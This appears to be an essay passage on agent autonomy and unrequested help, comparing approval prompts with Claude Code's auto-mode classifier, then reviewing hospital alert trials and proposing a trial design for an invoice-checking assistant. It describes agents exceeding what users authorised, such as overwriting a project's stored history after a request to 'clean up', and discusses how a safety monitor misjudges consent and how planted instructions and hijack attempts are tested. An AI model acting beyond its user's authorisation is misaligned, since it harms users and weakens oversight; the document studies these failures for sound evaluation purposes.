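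### What approval prompts catch

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users, arguing that people no longer read the permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of them. That figure proves little by itself, because a careful user would approve the same share if 97% of the requests were harmless.

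In one experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

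People added almost nothing to the automatic check. They refused only six commands that it would have allowed, so requiring both approvals for every command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so owners of a real database would probably do better. But the low stakes don't easily explain the decline over a session, because they were the same at the start as at the end. The decline looks like the alert fatigue that makes pilots and doctors ignore frequent warnings.

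Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if auto mode led to more sessions being flagged, its advantage across all sessions would be smaller or might disappear.

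People who defend prompts can point to another of Anthropic's figures. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Some of those rejections were surely about taste rather than safety, but users did give real answers when the decision was worth thinking about. This suggests that the trouble with prompts is that there are too many and they are too trivial.

The automatic check can also misjudge what the user has authorised. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the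 classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's stored history.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier's approval decisions. It also removes the web pages and files that the agent has read, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. Anthropic tells its models to treat such instructions as information rather than commands.

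An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested this defence with 720 attempts to hijack the agent, and none succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average when those models ran without the check, so the result is better evidence of the models' own resistance than of auto mode's protection.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe. He points out that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and he would like more independent confirmation because Anthropic was reporting on its own product. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious program when the project's own instructions describe the installation as routine. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm.

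### Which decisions to keep for people

The best argument for wider autonomy is that people have limited attention. Each needless prompt makes them less likely to read the next one properly, so requiring approval for every action can result in people checking very few of them. It can also lead people to turn the prompts off altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts. It therefore advises policymakers not to require approval of every action, and to consider instead whether people can monitor the agent and step in.

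Business users of auto mode also completed about 25% more code changes, although keener users may have adopted it first. Within Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025. Over the same period, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, so people had evidently been stepping in more than the later versions needed.

The case for keeping a person in each consequential decision is that a person can give consent and be held accountable, which is true even if people are no better than a classifier at spotting danger. A perfect classifier could predict that the office manager would agree to lose the deposit, but it couldn't agree on the manager's behalf or answer to the 24 people whose plans have changed. A person who makes the decision can be asked why, and can apologise or pay for the damage.

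Rare mistakes also matter more in a widely used model, because a single fault may produce the same false tip wherever the same circumstances arise, while a careless employee sends only one. Mitchell and colleagues (2025), whom Anthropic cites, go further and argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk grows with autonomy.

The first argument is about routine steps and the second about a small number of serious ones, so they conflict less than they seem to. The experiment with the testers is a good reason to stop asking people about every command, but it doesn't justify letting an agent cancel a booking, publish a document or write to the police without asking. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A designer who removes 490 trivial prompts from a day's work can concentrate on making the remaining ten clear, with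 the price, the people affected and the alternatives on one screen.

The harder disagreement is about who decides which steps are serious. If the agent decides, the user won't see the serious steps it misjudges as trivial. Fixed software rules are more predictable, but they will send the user some trivial steps for approval and let some serious ones through. The user isn't an ideal judge either when an action mainly affects other people, since someone in a hurry may think an email to 24 colleagues is trivial. An employer can settle some of this by deciding in advance which messages, payments and records always need a named person's approval, whichever employee is instructing the agent.

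## Testing whether the interventions help

An agent can stay within its permissions and time its messages well without improving anyone's decisions. The best evidence on whether unrequested help works comes from hospitals, where researchers have tested alerts in randomised trials with thousands of patients. Some alerts that seemed certain to help made no clear difference to patients, and one caused delays in treatment that patients needed.

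### Why most alerts about a rare problem are wrong

Suppose 20 of 1,000 cases need help. A system that catches 80% of those 20 raises 16 true alerts. If it also raises alerts in 10% of the other 980 cases, it adds 98 false ones, so 16 of its 114 alerts are right, or about 14%. This share, called precision, depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the problem is.

| System | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
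|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Catches every case that needs help | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| Raises false alarms in 1% of other cases | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| Watches a group in which 20% need help | 160 | 80 | 67% |

Catching every problem barely improves precision, because the false alerts come from the much larger group of cases with no problem. Cutting false alarms helps far more, and so does monitoring a narrower group in which the problem is more common.

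A precision of 14% can still be good enough. It means about six false alerts for each true one, so the alerts are worthwhile on average if a miss does more than six times as much harm as a false alarm. A missed case of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, easily does that much harm. But this calculation assumes that people read later alerts as carefully as the first.

### Override rates and alert fatigue

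*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 drug-allergy alerts that prescribers at a large Alabama hospital received in 2023. The prescribers overrode 98.9% of them.

Many of those overrides were probably right. Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest were for related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug, and in 52% they had received it after someone recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts. That seems plausible, but a patient who received a drug may not have tolerated it, so the software should also check for signs of a reaction afterwards.

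More worryingly, prescribers overrode alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions almost as often as the others (98.5% versus 98.9%). Physicians at the hospital said they often expected these alerts and picked a meaningless reason to dismiss them, which looks like alert fatigue.

Drug-allergy alerts are an extreme case, but high override rates are common. Staff at the same hospital overrode 81.3% of all alerts that interrupted them. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025), a review, cites override rates from 49% to 96% for drug-interaction alerts.

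A hospital can get more compliance by making an alert harder to dismiss. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), a study at a specialist hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54%, and reminders 1%. The three levels covered different kinds of problem, so how hard each alert was to dismiss may not explain the whole difference. A mandatory alert will also stop most of the prescriptions it flags whether or not they were mistakes.

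### A block that delayed treatment

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published a trial in 2010 that tested a near-absolute block on prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed, and Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter".

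When a clinician in the test group ordered both drugs, the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed the combination. In the control group, a pharmacist warned the clinician as usual. Penn Medicine reports that nearly 2,000 clinicians took part and that their orders set off 342 alerts. After 57.2% of the alerts in the test group, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the control group.

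The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the test group had not received one of the drugs when they needed it. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, though none of the four patients was harmed.

The block probably prevented about 85 orders that would have gone through under the usual system, or roughly 21 for each known delay. Whether that benefit outweighs the delays depends on how many of those patients would have bled, which can't be determined by counting orders after ten minutes. Some patients do need both drugs, and about 300 a year received them at the two hospitals, including some people with HIV.

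The ethics board at first rejected the study because the block seemed so obviously effective that leaving a control group without it would be unethical. If the hospitals had installed the block without a trial, they might have seen the large drop in dangerous orders and never looked for delays.

### Alerts that changed care but not outcomes

Acute kidney injury is a sudden drop in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It causes no symptoms, and doctors often miss it. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a pop-up alert on 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. For half the patients, the alert appeared when a doctor or another clinician who could write orders opened the record. For the others, the software logged the alert without showing it to anyone.

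The alert slightly changed what clinicians did. They ordered a fluid drip for 38.4% of patients in the alert group and 34.8% of the others, and recorded the kidney injury in 70.0% and 63.0% of cases, respectively. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of the others. The relative risk was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13).

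The same proportion of patients died in both groups, 8.9%, but that average concealed a large difference between hospitals.

| Hospitals | Deaths with the alert | Deaths without it | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 7.9% | 9.0% | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 15.6% | 8.6% | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |

Wilson and colleagues call these results "hypothesis generating" and say it is too early to attribute the deaths to the hospitals' non-teaching status. They had planned to examine each hospital separately, and grouped them into teaching and non-teaching hospitals only after seeing the results. The non-teaching hospitals had only 765 of the patients. The researchers could not find a mechanism, and extra fluids, other alerts and the type of clinician did not explain the deaths.

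Still, chance would rarely produce a gap this large (p = 0.003), and the death rate without the alert matched those hospitals' rate from two years before the trial. The alert may have distracted clinicians from more important work or pushed them to act unnecessarily. The evidence doesn't establish that the alert caused deaths, but it gives hospitals good reason not to assume that such alerts are harmless. The trial had enrolled patients without their consent partly because the risk was considered minimal.

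Later evidence is slightly more favourable. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies of 41,837 patients in total. Alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury, but not with fewer deaths.

### A language model that checks every visit

In clinics run by the Kenyan company Penda Health, an assistant called AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes as they type, without being asked. It shows a green signal for no issues, yellow for minor ones or red for critical ones. An earlier version ran only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025). In that non-randomised study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, and all those surveyed said it had improved their care.

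Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then ran a randomised trial in 16 of the clinics. They assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year medical diploma, to work with or without the assistant. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included patients returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

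Treatment failed for 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the clinics' patients were split unevenly between the groups. The largest clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group.

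Neither this trial nor the kidney trial found a clear benefit. Wilson and colleagues had said in advance that a 20% relative reduction would justify an alert that interrupts people, and their interval excludes a reduction that large. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, and they can rule out a benefit of that size but not a modest one. Detecting modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

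The assistant did improve the clinical records. Experts who reviewed the records of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. Some of that improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, since officers could copy the model's suggestions into them.

One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that she had referred a boy to a specialist because of the tool and would have missed his condition "on any other day". Such stories show that an alert can help, but not how often, and nobody reports the opposite cases, in which a distracted clinician overlooked a problem.

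Experts rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and officers followed only 20% of the alerts in full. GPT-4o is now well behind the best models, so a newer one might give better advice, but that won't help much if officers keep acting on only part of it.

### Trials in which patients did better

Some alerts seem to save lives. CONCERN, an early-warning system for hospital patients, uses patterns in nurses' records to estimate who is getting worse. Researchers tested it in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in units with the system, compared with 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death for every 250 patients.

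CONCERN also increased unanticipated transfers to intensive care by 24.9%, according to Columbia DBMI's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*. These transfers may be part of how the system helped, if staff moved patients while there was still time to treat them. But hospitals usually count such transfers as a bad sign, so a hospital that judged the system only by transfers would have rejected it.

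The evidence on sepsis alerts is harder to interpret. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) studied 60,055 patients. The alert first ran silently on all 45 wards. Every two months, five more wards, chosen in random order, began showing it to staff, as *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes. The 90-day death rate was 3.2% with the alert visible and 3.1% with it hidden, but after statistical adjustment the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert visible.

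Sensible Medicine points out that the benefit appears only after adjustment. Some adjustment is necessary in such a design, because the visible alerts came later on average and the pandemic disrupted some wards. But the conclusion then depends on the statistical model, so it is less secure than one based on a difference in the raw figures. Staff who saw the alert also called resuscitation teams more often, and more of their patients started dialysis or caught *C. difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics.

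Smaller trials show faster treatment. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes one of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. An alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the typical wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital.

Sepsis treatment works better when it starts sooner, whereas acute kidney injury in general has no proven treatment. The sepsis alert for emergency patients also reached a pharmacist who could act on it, while the kidney alert didn't go to pharmacists or nurses and made no patient-specific recommendations. Comparing different trials can't prove what made the difference, but these contrasts fit the argument in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (2026) that the benefit may depend on everything from detection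 to response. A Korean trial will test how much cardiac-arrest alerts help when staff aren't required to change their routines. Its researchers expect to submit their first results in 2027, according to *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*.

### Why acceptance rates mislead

Many teams judge an assistant by how often people accept its suggestions, because software can count clicks automatically. This acceptance rate can overstate or understate how much the assistant helps.

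Overriding an alert may be a good response. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's record or talk to the patient, so those alerts worked if the clinicians did what they said.

Acceptance may also be a mistake, since people often follow wrong advice, and partial acceptance can hide poor decisions. In the Kenyan trial, officers followed at least part of the advice in 77% of the red alerts that experts reviewed, but the experts thought their decision to follow or reject the advice was justified in only 28% of those alerts.

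A designer can also raise the acceptance rate without helping anyone, by making suggestions harder to refuse or by suggesting only what people were about to do anyway, so a high rate is weak evidence that the interventions help.

| Measure | How to collect it |
|---|---|
| Decision quality | Reviewers judge the final decision without knowing whether an alert appeared |
| Delay | Record the time to the right action, including in cases where the alert was wrong |
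| Errors on wrong advice | Count how often people follow advice that reviewers reject, or plant wrong advice in a simulation |
| Recovery time | Measure how long people take to resume what they were doing |
| Switching off | Track how many users disable or mute the feature each month |
| Harm from silence | Compare errors in cases without an alert with errors in similar cases where nobody had the system |

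The last measure is needed because people who rely on alerts may overlook problems that the system doesn't flag, as Skitka's students did.

Few studies test whether the interventions help. Only three of the 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) measured clinical outcomes. The others reported how accurately a model predicted sepsis.

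### A test plan

Suppose an office pays 1,000 invoices a week, and 20 of them contain a mistake such as a duplicate charge. An assistant could warn clerks about suspicious invoices, with the same accuracy as the system in the first example. The office could test the assistant in four steps.

1. **Run it silently.** For several weeks, including the end of a month, the software logs every alert it would have shown. The office learns that it would get 114 alerts a week, 16 of them right. It also finds triggers that misfire. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a hospital alert about checking newly admitted patients' medicines that appeared when outpatient staff opened a record.
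2. **Compare the log with what people did.** If clerks had already caught 12 of the 16 mistakes, the assistant would add at most four catches a week, or one for every 28 alerts. It could wait until a clerk is about to approve the invoice, which would avoid pointless alerts about those 12. But if clerks approve all the correct invoices that the assistant wrongly suspects, only 4 of the remaining 102 alerts would be right, so it would need a higher threshold.
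3. **Run a randomised trial.** Silent running can't show how people will react. The office should randomise clerks rather than invoices, because a clerk who sees alerts on some invoices may learn to check the others differently. With only a few clerks, it can turn the assistant on and off for each of them in randomly chosen weeks.
4. **Watch for alert fatigue.** After the launch, the software should keep a small random share of alerts silent, so the office can see whether the visible ones still help. Warning signs include faster dismissals, the same default reason every time, and equal treatment of serious and trivial alerts.

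The trial needs to be larger than most people would guess. If clerks working alone pay six wrong invoices per 1,000, and the assistant reduces that to two, the office needs about 3,900 invoices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That takes about eight weeks. One clerk's invoices are not independent of each other, and adjusting for this as Agweyu and colleagues did extends the trial to about 12 weeks.

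A third group could have the same assistant available only on request. The control groups in the kidney and Kenyan trials had no visible alert or assistant, so those trials tested the combined effect of the help and of offering it unasked. An assistant might be useful even if its interruptions add nothing. Adding the third group would extend the trial to about 18 weeks, or longer if the difference between requested and unrequested help is small.

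### Deciding in advance what the result will mean

The office should write down how it will respond to the results before it sees them. For example, it might decide that three fewer wrong payments per 1,000 invoices would justify the interruptions. Otherwise, if records improve but outcomes don't, supporters and sceptics can both claim to be right, and the assistant will probably stay as it is.

| Result | Change |
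|---|---|
| At least three fewer, the interval excludes zero, and other errors and delays do not rise | More initiative: test a version that holds a suspicious payment until a clerk confirms it |
| The interval rules out a reduction of three | Less initiative: replace the pop-up with a list that clerks can open |
| The on-request group does as well, and the interval rules out a worthwhile difference | Less initiative: answer only when asked |
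| The interval includes both zero and three | No change: continue the trial |
| Clerks make more errors on invoices without an alert, or urgent payments arrive late | Less initiative: turn off the alerts and find the cause |

A good result for a warning doesn't justify a block, because a block can cause harm that a warning can't. Strom's trial of a block found delays that clinicians could have avoided if they had been able to dismiss the alert. The version that holds payments therefore needs its own trial, which would end early if late payments exceeded a set limit.

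Safety reviews should also look at each site separately. In the kidney trial, an outside board reviewed the results four times, but only for all the hospitals combined, so it could easily miss a rise in deaths at two of them. Checking every site will produce some false alarms, so a reviewer who sees a possible problem should first check the records and collect more data. If the possible harm is death rather than a late payment, it makes sense to suspend the alert at that site in the meantime.
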